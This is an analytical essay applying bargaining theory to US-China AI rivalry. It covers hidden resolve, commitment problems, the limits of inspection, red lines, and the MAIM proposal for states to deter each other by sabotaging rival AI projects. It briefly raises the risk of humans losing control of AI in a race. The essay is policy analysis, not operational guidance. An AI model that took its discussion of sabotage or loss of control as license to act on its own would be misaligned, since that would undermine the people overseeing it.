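# Hidden Resolve and Intentions Between AI Rivals: The Limits of Inspection and the Use of Costly Signals

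## Why rivals fail to settle, and what they hide from each other

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each government worries about what the other would do with a lead. In principle, they could settle the matter by agreement. Scholars of international relations have long studied whether rivals settle or fight, and they usually treat conflict as failed bargaining. Fighting destroys things of value, so if both sides could foresee roughly how a conflict would end, they could agree on that result in advance and divide what the fighting would have destroyed. Scholars therefore try to explain why rivals so often fail to reach such agreements.

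Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rivals may fail to settle even when their leaders reason well and care about the costs of war. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them. The second is a commitment problem. One side would later gain by breaking its promise, and because everyone can see this, the other side has little reason to trust the promise even when nobody is hiding anything.

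### The rivals and what they might agree on

Companies build most of the AI systems in question, but a government may well treat a foreign company's models as part of the foreign state's power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, this way. They also point to US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Yet CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home state. Chinese officials who want to know what the Americans are planning must therefore learn the plans of several companies as well as those of the US government, and American officials face the same problem with China.

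In a modest bargain, the rivals agree to warn each other of danger. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. A far more ambitious bargain would limit training. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The leader might also give the other side access to its models, or a share of the wealth they produce, if the other side agrees to stay behind.

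The ambitious bargains look distant. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Rivals that fail to agree may end up in a race rather than a war, with each side training as fast as it can and cutting corners on safety because it expects the other to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists among the dangers of such a race that people lose control of the AI altogether, whichever country built it. A preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage that aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, would be worse for relations between the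 two states. Examples include a cyber operation that ruins a training run and a missile strike on a data centre.

Patell and Guest argue that a government might attack a data centre to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A government that expected the United States to gain such a lead, and to use it against that government's survival, might accept even some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. It is far from clear that AI can provide such a lead, since its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But the decision to launch a preventive attack depends on what the frightened government believes,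 and it may attack before anyone knows whether AI can provide such a lead.

### A settlement that both sides prefer

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over how the world uses advanced AI. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.05, in the same units as the prize.

For B, a fight is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 on average, so B should accept any share from 0.35 up. For A, a fight is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so A will give B up to 0.5. Any share for B between 0.35 and 0.5 leaves both better off than fighting would, and this interval is called the bargaining range. It is 0.15 wide because a settlement saves the 0.1 that A would waste by fighting and the 0.05 that B would.

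Fearon writes the same thing from A's side. If A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *a* for A and *b* for B, any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both sides than fighting. Here that range is 0.5 to 0.65. Such a range exists whenever fighting costs something, so the fact that each side expected to gain from a war doesn't explain why they fought. In this example, A could expect to gain 0.5 from fighting and B 0.35, but both would still do better to settle.

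The result rests on three fairly undemanding assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly. The leaders must not prefer a coin toss for everything to a sure half. And the prize must be divisible, which a reader might doubt for AI, since at most one side can hold a decisive lead. Fearon replies to such doubts that people can usually share an indivisible prize by paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots; he notes that Mafia families have allotted construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposed indivisibilities are really commitment problems, which seems right for AI. Washington and Beijing could in theory draw lots for who gets to superintelligence first, but the loser would have to rely on the winner's good behaviour afterwards.

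### Four things a rival might want to know

The 0.4 in the example concerns **capability**, which is what an actor can do. Questions about capability include whether a Chinese developer has enough chips to train a model of a given size, and whether the resulting model could break into American power grids.

The 0.05 reflects **resolve**, meaning how much loss or risk an actor will accept rather than give way. The cost term in Fearon's model measures physical damage relative to the value the actor puts on winning. A government that would give up its access to foreign chips, or run a real risk of war, rather than accept second place in AI therefore has high resolve and a low cost in the model.

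A **red line** is the point in a rival's progress or conduct at which an actor would attack, sabotage or break off an agreement. In the example, B's red line is a share of 0.35, below which B fights. In AI, Beijing's red line might be the moment when American systems begin to design their own successors without human help, if that would lead it to order sabotage.

**Intentions** are what an actor plans or would choose to do later, including how it would use an AI lead. The example leaves them out because A and B divide their prize once and have no later dealings. In a real AI race, the winner would have years in which to share the gains or threaten its rival's survival, and the rival would want to know which to expect. Outsiders must judge intentions from conduct. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while a US congressional commission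 recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI.

### Why asking does not help

Suppose first that the rivals disagree about capability. B has secretly made an advance and believes its chance of winning is 0.6, while A still puts B's chance at 0.4. B now wants at least 0.55 and A offers at most 0.5, so there is no longer a bargaining range. Something like this happened in 1904, when the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia, while Russian leaders thought they could hardly lose and made no real concessions. Much of the difference between these estimates came from what Japan knew about its own army and, thanks to better intelligence, about Russia's.

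AI makes such disagreements likely because it "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and existing measures of what a model can do are imprecise. Inspectors from the other side would count AI chips, check model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and compare training runs with what the developer had declared. They would learn mainly what a rival can do, so they could settle the 0.4 without making the 0.05 any clearer.

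Fearon's reading of the historical record suggests that resolve often matters, so this gap is not a small one. If hidden strength often drove crises, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader reasoned this way, but he says leaders very commonly revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. This was one scholar's judgement in 1995, not a count of cases, but it gives some reason to look for the causes of crises in hidden resolve.

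A can't simply ask B how resolute it is, because B may have a reason to lie. Suppose B could be one of two types. A resolute B has a fighting cost of 0.05 and will fight if offered less than 0.35. An irresolute B has a cost of 0.25 and would settle for 0.15. If A believed whatever B told it, and offered no more than it had to, an irresolute B would get 0.15 by telling the truth and 0.35 by claiming to be resolute. Both types would therefore claim to be resolute, so A would learn nothing from the answer.

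This is **cheap talk**, a statement that carries no penalty and binds nobody. Fearon proves a general version for a game in which A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. B may first announce anything about its vital interests, but unless A picks its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announced. The risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Outside this game, cheap talk can convey information when the parties' interests overlap enough. A state that expects many similar disputes may also speak truthfully to protect its reputation.

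The incentive to lie is reversed for intentions, since the aggressive side gains by claiming to be peaceful. A government that planned to subdue its rivals once it had superintelligence would want them calm in the meantime, so it would promise to share the benefits, using the same words as a government that meant to share them.

Both lies mattered in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it made little difference in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A bluffing Russia would have issued the same warning. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he backed Austria because he feared that Germany would look like the aggressor and lose support at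 home and in Britain. For the same reason, he avoided asking London directly what Britain would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, when backing down had already become harder for Austria and Germany.

A milder case is the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Perhaps both leaders meant it, and going on television does put a little reputation at stake. But a leader who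 fully intended to automate his forces could have agreed to the same sentence at the same risk to his reputation.

Hidden resolve need not end in conflict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. Private information between AI rivals is therefore a reason to expect a higher risk of conflict, but it doesn't let us predict an attack on any given date.

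### When nothing is hidden and agreement still fails

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side hides anything. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year from now on, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 10 today. The odds are the same as before, and the costs grow in proportion to the total value, so a fight costs A 1 and B 0.5. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5.

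Both sides know that next year A will finish an AI system that permanently raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. From then on, B could get no more than the equivalent of 0.05 a year by fighting, so A will offer only that much. Even if A gives B this year's entire prize, B gets 1 now and 0.05 a year afterwards, for a total of 1.45. B attacks because this is much less than the 3.5 it can get by fighting now.

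A permanent split with 0.4 for B would have been better for both sides. B would get 4 instead of 3.5, and A would get 6 instead of the 5 it gets from a fight. A would willingly promise this split today, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's general condition, the declining side attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, *b* is the declining side's cost of fighting and δ is the weight on next year's prize. With the numbers above, B attacks if A's future chance of winning exceeds about 0.67, which A can reach without a superweapon. B would attack even if it did not fear an invasion, because of the peace it would have to accept later.

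An advantage in striking first can have a similar effect. In the single-prize example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A now needs a share of 0.6 to leave B alone, and B needs 0.45 to leave A alone. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every settlement by themselves. He thinks they more often shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for mistakes about resolve.

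Rivals may bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Likewise, whoever gives up chips or model weights will be in a weaker position in the next negotiation. For the same reason, though, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of what makes it stronger. Fearon cites the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. An AI leader that shared its models with its rival would be doing much the same.

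The fear that the United States would misuse an AI lead can be a problem of information or of commitment. If Chinese leaders don't know whether Americans would want to threaten China's survival, good evidence about American intentions would calm them. Patell and Guest call the danger in that case purely informational. If Chinese leaders think any government with so large a lead would be tempted to break its word, evidence of present goodwill won't reassure them, and the United States would have to limit what it could gain or do by breaking its promise.

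## Bargaining over AI when capabilities are known and resolve is not

Hidden resolve can cause a conflict even if both sides would keep every promise they made. Suppose the American government proposes to China how the two countries should divide the benefits of advanced AI. China can accept or fight, perhaps by sabotaging American data centres. The United States wants to offer as little as China will accept, but doesn't know how little that is. A smaller offer leaves the United States with more if China accepts, but makes China more likely to fight. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tension for any state that makes demands. The state wants the largest concessions it can get and wants to avoid war, but larger demands make war more likely.

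The next three cases use hypothetical numbers. The prize is again worth 1, and fighting again reduces A's payoff by 0.1. B's chance of winning is now either 0.4 or 0.6, and A thinks these are equally likely. A makes one offer, and B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much to B as fighting.

### One offer to a rival with something to hide

Suppose first that A knows a fight would cost B 0.05, so that only B's strength is in doubt. A weak B, with a 0.4 chance of winning, accepts anything from 0.35 up. A strong B accepts nothing below 0.55. If A offers 0.55, B accepts whether weak or strong, and A keeps 0.45. If A offers 0.35, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.65, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The average of 0.65 and 0.3 is 0.475, slightly better than 0.45. A therefore offers 0.35, and the two fight half the time.

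Inspectors who could measure B's strength exactly would remove this risk. A would offer 0.35 to a weak B and 0.55 to a strong one, B would accept, and A's average payoff would rise to 0.55. Each type of B would get the same as it did without the inspectors.

Now suppose B's resolve is hidden too. A fight might cost B 0.05 or 0.3, with equal probability, and B's strength gives no clue as to which. A weak B accepts 0.35 if it is resolute and 0.10 if it is irresolute. A strong B accepts 0.55 if resolute and 0.30 if irresolute. A has four offers worth considering:

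| Offer to B | Who fights | Chance of conflict | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Nobody | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | A strong, resolute B | 1/4 | 0.5625 |
| 0.30 | Any resolute B | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | All except a weak, irresolute B | 3/4 | 0.50 |

A's best offer to B is 0.35. B accepts three times in four, leaving A with 0.65. One time in four B is strong and rejects the offer, and A gets 0.3 from fighting.

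Finally, suppose inspectors measure B's strength exactly but learn nothing about its resolve. If they find that B is weak, A can offer 0.35 and be sure of keeping 0.65. But if A offers 0.10, it keeps 0.9 when B is irresolute and gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight when B is resolute, an average of 0.7. If they find that B is strong, the safe offer of 0.55 leaves A with 0.45, while an offer of 0.30 gives it 0.7 when B is irresolute and 0.3 when B is resolute, an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer in both cases, and a resolute B fights. Accurate inspection has doubled the risk of conflict to one half.

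### Why better knowledge of strength can make things worse

When only strength was hidden, inspection removed all of A's uncertainty. When resolve was hidden too, A's uncertainty about strength had kept its offer fairly generous before inspection. An offer of 0.35 would satisfy both a weak, resolute B and a strong, irresolute one. Cutting it to 0.30 would have saved A only 0.05 in each settlement and led the weak, resolute B to fight. Once A knows how strong B is, a low offer saves it 0.25 whenever B is irresolute, which is enough to justify risking a fight.

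The inspection raises A's average payoff from 0.5625 to 0.6 and cuts B's from 0.4 to 0.325. B therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has no hostile plans. Meirowitz and Sartori reach a similar conclusion about arming in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*. In their models, states choose their military capacity before they bargain, and have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about it even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war.

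The result depends on the numbers. When A knows B's strength, it gambles on the low offer if

π*d* > (1 − π)(*a* + *b*),

where π is the chance that B is irresolute, *d* is the difference between the two types' costs of fighting, *a* is A's cost and *b* is the resolute type's cost. The left side is what A expects to save with the low offer, and the right side is what it expects to lose by fighting a resolute B instead of settling with it. Here these are 0.125 and 0.075. B's chance of winning does not appear in the condition, so A would still gamble however precisely the inspectors measured B's strength.

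But if an irresolute B's cost were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the left side would drop to 0.05 and A would make the safe offer. Inspection would then cut the risk of conflict from 1/4 to zero. It would do the same with the cost at 0.3 if A thought B had less than a 3/8 chance of being irresolute. Inspection therefore does harm in this example only because A thinks B may well have a lot to lose from a fight.

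The result in the example also depends on strength and resolve being unrelated. If a strong B were always resolute and a weak B never were, inspectors who measured strength would also learn B's resolve, and no risk would remain. There may be some such link in AI, since a government that has made great sacrifices to build data centres is likely to be both more capable and more determined. But the link would have to be fairly tight for inspectors to infer what that government would risk from the number of chips it has.

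### Settlements without any risk of war

Perhaps A and B need a better procedure than a single offer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) ask what any procedure could achieve, whether direct talks, arbitration or a long series of offers, without analysing each one separately. In any procedure, what each side does depends on its type, so one can imagine a simpler arrangement in which each side reports its type and receives the result its behaviour would have produced. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by reporting falsely. If no such arrangement avoids war, no actual procedure can. Fey and Ramsay also assume that either side can reject a settlement and fight, because no court has authority over states.

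They treat uncertainty about costs separately from uncertainty about the chance of winning. They illustrate hidden costs with Britain's Foreign Office in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. They illustrate hidden strength with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

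If only costs are hidden, a settlement without any risk of war always exists. An arbitrator could divide the prize according to the known odds, giving 0.4 to a weak B and 0.6 to A. Both sides would accept this split because it lies inside the bargaining range whatever their costs are.

Such a settlement can't reward resolve. If it did, an irresolute B would again pretend to be resolute, with no danger of war to deter it. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in any procedure with voluntary agreements, different types expect different payoffs if and only if there is some chance of war. If a side's cost of fighting might be as low as zero, a settlement without risk of war must give each side an expected share equal to its chance of winning. A government that wants better terms because it cares more about AI than its rival does can get them only by risking war.

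However, A might not agree to arbitration. Dividing the prize by the odds would give A 0.6 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, while its own low offers earn 0.7 and 0.5 on average. According to *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019), a state that could choose the bargaining procedure would choose an ultimatum or another procedure with the same result. In *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation* (Leventoğlu, 2011), one side also sets the procedure, and the likelihood of war then depends on the nature of the hidden information. So inspectors who settled the question of strength would make a peaceful division possible, but the side with the stronger bargaining position might still prefer to gamble on a low offer.

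If strength is hidden, a riskless settlement may not exist. Fey and Ramsay's test is to add up the chances of winning that the strongest type of each side would expect, then subtract 1. If the combined cost of fighting is smaller than the result, no voluntary procedure can rule out war. Otherwise, some procedure can.

In the case where only B's strength was hidden, A put its own chance of winning at 0.5, while a strong B knew its chance was 0.6. These chances exceed 1 by 0.1, which is less than the combined cost of fighting, 0.15, so a riskless settlement exists. For example, an arbitrator could give B 0.55 whatever its type. A could have offered this itself, but did better on average by offering 0.35. If a fight cost A only 0.04 and B only 0.03, A would expect 0.46 from fighting and a strong B would expect 0.57. Together they would expect 1.03, so no division of a prize worth 1 could satisfy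 both. A third country could close the gap by adding 0.03 of its own, but Fey and Ramsay warn that the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

Hidden strength is more troublesome than hidden costs because B's strength also affects what A can expect from a war. A strong B knows it is more dangerous than A supposes, so it needs generous terms. To rule out war, A must offer equally generous terms to every weaker type, because otherwise weaker types would pretend to be strong. When the costs of war are low, A would rather fight than offer every type such terms.

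Measuring AI capabilities can therefore be more useful than the three cases suggest. A covert cyber operation against a training run might cause both sides only small losses compared with the stakes, in which case hidden strength could rule out every riskless settlement. Accurate inspectors would make such a settlement possible again, even if they learned nothing about resolve.

Inspectors might still miss a rival's hidden desire to conquer, which has much the same effect as hidden strength. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel and Bils, 2018) studies uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other. When one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty has the same structure as uncertainty about who would win.

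### Incomplete evidence about strength

Real inspectors could probably only narrow the range of a rival's possible strength. Reed (2003) showed that war becomes less likely when a state's estimate of its chance of winning becomes less spread out but keeps the same average. However, *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) points out that informative evidence usually moves the average as well, which changes what the state demands.

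In Fey's model, A starts by treating every chance of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then receives one report, which is good news with a probability equal to its true chance of winning. With war costs of 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B, Fey's formulas imply that without a report A demands 0.9 of the prize and the risk of war is 85%. After bad news, A demands only 0.75, yet the risk rises to 91%. The bad news makes A more certain about B, but it also gives A reason to think B is stronger, and the smaller demand does not fully make up for this.

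Bad news raises the risk of war in this way whenever the two sides' combined cost of fighting is less than a quarter of the prize. More reports don't necessarily fix this. If A receives five reports and the combined cost is below about 0.12 of the prize, there is at least a one in six chance that the reports leave the risk of war higher than it would be without them. With enough reports, the risk of war goes to zero.

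A must decide whether to send inspectors before it knows what they will find, so the relevant figure is the average risk over good and bad news. The two are equally likely at the outset, and good news lowers the risk to about 74% with the same costs. The average risk with one report is therefore about 83%, slightly less than with none. In the earlier example, inspection raised the average risk because B's resolve was hidden as well as its strength.

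A rival may not know its own strength either. A government might have to run secret tests to find out whether its AI models could break into foreign power grids. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies such a case. The side that receives an offer can first pay to learn its strength, and the other side doesn't know whether it has. If learning is very expensive, the receiver never learns and there is no war. If learning is cheap, the receiver always learns and sometimes fights. The risk of war is highest when the expense is between these extremes and the receiver learns only some of the time.

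This can happen, for example, when the proposer makes a stingy offer, hoping the receiver has discovered its own weakness. A receiver that hasn't run the tests refuses the offer, so a war may break out that more knowledge would have prevented. Greater initial uncertainty can even lead to more peace in this model, but only if the uncertainty is already large and is mostly about the receiver's own costs. When it is mostly about relative power, more uncertainty leads to more war.

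There is some evidence that better intelligence helps. *A Spy in the Fold*, a doctoral dissertation, analyses the text of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the US president, from 1961 to 1973. High-grade intelligence was associated with a drop of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of crisis events. But such intelligence can cover a rival's plans as well as its forces, so the figure doesn't show how much knowing about the forces alone would have helped. Fey describes the earlier statistical evidence as mixed. One study found little support for the idea that battles help to end wars by revealing information, while another found preliminary support for the idea that less military uncertainty means less conflict.

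### When A can make another offer

The worked cases allow A a single offer, after which B must accept or fight. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, object that many real disputes end peacefully after several offers and counteroffers, and that it isn't clear why a state would stop bargaining to fight a wasteful war. In their model, a peaceful agreement is possible as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. Fey and Ramsay note that resolute and irresolute types get the same payoff from such an agreement, as their theorem requires.

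The objection is strong when only resolve is hidden. Suppose inspectors have shown that B is weak, and A offers 0.10. If only a resolute B would refuse, a refusal tells A that B is resolute, and A then does better to offer 0.35 and keep 0.65 than to fight for 0.5. But an irresolute B can foresee this and will also refuse 0.10. A then gains nothing from the low offer and might as well start with 0.35, which either type of B accepts. The low offer helps A only if B believes it is final. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) notes that much formal work on crises assumes strong powers of commitment, even though scholars doubt that anyone can enforce agreements between states.

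Extra offers don't help if everyone knows which one will be the last. When Fey adds a second offer to his model of hidden strength, every type of B refuses the first, and the second then works exactly as a single offer would. AI rivals could face such a deadline if, for example, B could sabotage a training run only before it finished.

The Coase conjecture in economics gives a general reason to expect quick agreement when bargaining has no deadline. A seller who can cut the price very often cannot hold out for a high price, because buyers know that a lower one is coming. In the standard version, only the buyer knows how much it values the goods, and that value doesn't affect what the goods are worth to the seller. Hidden resolve is similar, since B's cost of fighting doesn't change what A would get from a war.

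*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) shows that the argument can fail when strength is hidden. In its model, A keeps making offers to B while they fight, and either side may collapse at any moment, though a weak B is more likely to collapse than a strong one. A strong B won't accept less than it expects from fighting to the end. If that amount plus what A expects from fighting to the end exceeds the whole prize, the fighting can last a long time, however quickly A makes offers. A weak B can pretend to be strong and hold out for a strong B's terms, so A won't offer those terms until B has survived long enough to convince A that it is strong.

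Single-offer models may also be less restrictive than they look. Fey and Kenkel find that for every equilibrium outcome of a complex negotiation, some take-it-or-leave-it offer produces the same risk of war and the same division of benefits, though it is not necessarily the offer A would choose. A long negotiation might have the same result as an offer of 0.35 to a weak B, with no risk of war, or as an offer of 0.10, which would lead a resolute B to fight.

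## Hidden red lines and the risk of crossing them

In the bargains above, A makes offers and B answers them, but an AI race may involve no offers. A developer keeps improving its systems, and a rival government tolerates each advance until one crosses the government's red line and the government attacks. The developer might have stopped a step earlier if it had known where the line was.

Inspection does little to show a developer where its rival's red line is. Inspectors who visit the developer's data centres can report its progress to the rival, but they can't tell the developer how much progress the rival will tolerate. Sending inspectors to the rival wouldn't help much either, because the line depends on what a few leaders would decide in a crisis, and they may not have made up their minds.

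### Ten steps towards an unknown line

Suppose a developer can take ten steps towards superintelligence. One of these steps will make the rival attack, and the developer thinks it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each safe step is worth 1 to the developer. An attack is worth −5 and ends the project, but the developer keeps what it gained from earlier steps.

The first step has a 1/10 chance of triggering an attack. If nothing happens, the line must lie at one of the nine remaining steps, so the second step has a 1/9 chance, the third 1/8 and the fourth 1/7. A step that triggers an attack with probability *p* has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*, so continuing is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 1/6. The fifth step would carry a risk of exactly 1/6 and bring no expected gain, so the developer stops after four. Together, the four steps carry a 40% risk of attack, although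 none carries a risk above 1/7.

The developer goes further if an attack would hurt it less. If the harm from an attack is *c*, a whole number from 0 to 9, the developer takes 9 − *c* steps. For example, it takes seven steps and runs a 70% risk when the harm is 2, and takes no steps when the harm is 9.

If the rival announced its line and the developer believed it, the developer would stop one step short of it and the rival would not attack. The developer's average gain would rise from 1 to 4.5. A rival with its line at step 3 would benefit too, because it would no longer have to attack.

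But suppose the rival's line is at step 8, and the rival would always rather the developer stopped sooner. If the rival says nothing, the developer takes four steps. If it tells the truth, the developer takes seven. If it claims that its line is at step 3, and the developer believes it, the developer takes only two. A rival with a distant line therefore gains by claiming a near one, just as an irresolute B gained by claiming to be resolute. The developer can foresee this, so unless something binds the rival to its announcement, the developer will ignore it and the risk will stay at 40%.

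Accurate inspectors would make a red line safer to approach once the developer knows where it is, even though they couldn't find it for the developer. Suppose the developer knows that the line is at step 8, but half the time the rival counts one step too many. The seventh step, which should have been safe, then has an even chance of triggering an attack. Accurate inspectors would remove this risk.

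### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from bidding for dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear rivals. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the proposal starts from the forecast that great powers will use force to stop a rival from building superintelligence on its own. A state that expects this may decide not to try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that, unlike a race, mutual deterrence of this kind would slow both sides down.

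Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had harmed it, as soon as it saw the rival's project as an imminent threat. Much therefore depends on what would count as an imminent threat and who could foresee one.

The proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AI systems conduct fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend this as a useful red line. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves, and they distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. But a developer could move from assistance to autonomy gradually, with its staff approving fewer decisions each month. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on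 the red line and still disagree about when a developer had crossed it.

The developer's own staff would probably be the first to know that a red line had been crossed, perhaps before their government did. A foreign government can find large data centres by their size and heat, but it needs spies, stolen messages or inspectors to learn how much of the research there is still done by humans. Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states could find out, because security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues, however, that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal allows.

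Better security would make it even harder for rivals to see into each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for AI projects to be secure enough to stop the best state hackers from stealing their weights, but it also raises the question of whether such security might do harm by limiting what other countries can see. It adds that sabotage threats depend on how long a state would need to build a covert data centre.

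Even a rival that saw a recursion begin might not have time to stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption of the scheme: that there is some level of progress which rivals can both detect and interrupt in time. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that if a recursion did turn out to be too late a trigger, better transparency would let states commit to an earlier one. An earlier red line would give rivals more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary commercial research, so the developer would have more to gain by crossing it and the rival would find an attack harder to justify.

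In response to the complaint about poor visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this problem makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair point, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion may also feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report, since doing nothing could make its promise look empty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a partial remedy, which is to follow an alarm from the first monitors with more expensive but more reliable checks, such as sending in inspectors or reviewing logs.

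Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the American think tank RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. In the ten-step example, the extra loss from an attack would then be near 0, and the developer would take nine steps at a 90% risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a developer that continues despite them. The developer would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and it might choose less alarming methods. Rivals could also start with minor sabotage and increase it to show the developer how seriously they took the matter. If the developer then fortified its data centres and refused to talk, the rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This inference seems weak, because a developer with peaceful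 plans would also want to protect its data centres from sabotage.

The case for starting small is stronger, and the ten-step example partly supports it. Suppose the rival answers a crossing with minor sabotage that causes the developer a loss of 1, after which the developer stops. The developer now takes eight steps and has an 80% chance of crossing the line, up from 40%. But its expected loss from attacks falls from 2 (a 40% chance of losing 5) to 0.8 (an 80% chance of losing 1).

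This works only if the developer realises it has been sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whether or not it could identify the saboteur. However, a developer that blames a failed training run on faulty chips learns nothing about anyone's red line. Minor sabotage may also stop being an option. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. States would then have only missile strikes to threaten, which it calls a "dangerously unstable situation".

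### What leaders believe about AI

Where a government draws its line depends on what it thinks the rival will be able to do after crossing it. Wildeford rejects MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

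A government might attack even if the critics are right. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself, and he doesn't expect it before the 2030s. But he thinks that what leaders believe about its arrival and effects matters more for deterrence than the truth does. Inspectors could correct a leader's mistake about how far a project had got, but not about what finishing it would make possible.

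A state can also be too pessimistic about its rival. Mueller points out that China's leaders may have no interest in sabotaging American AI. They might prefer to let American companies go first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

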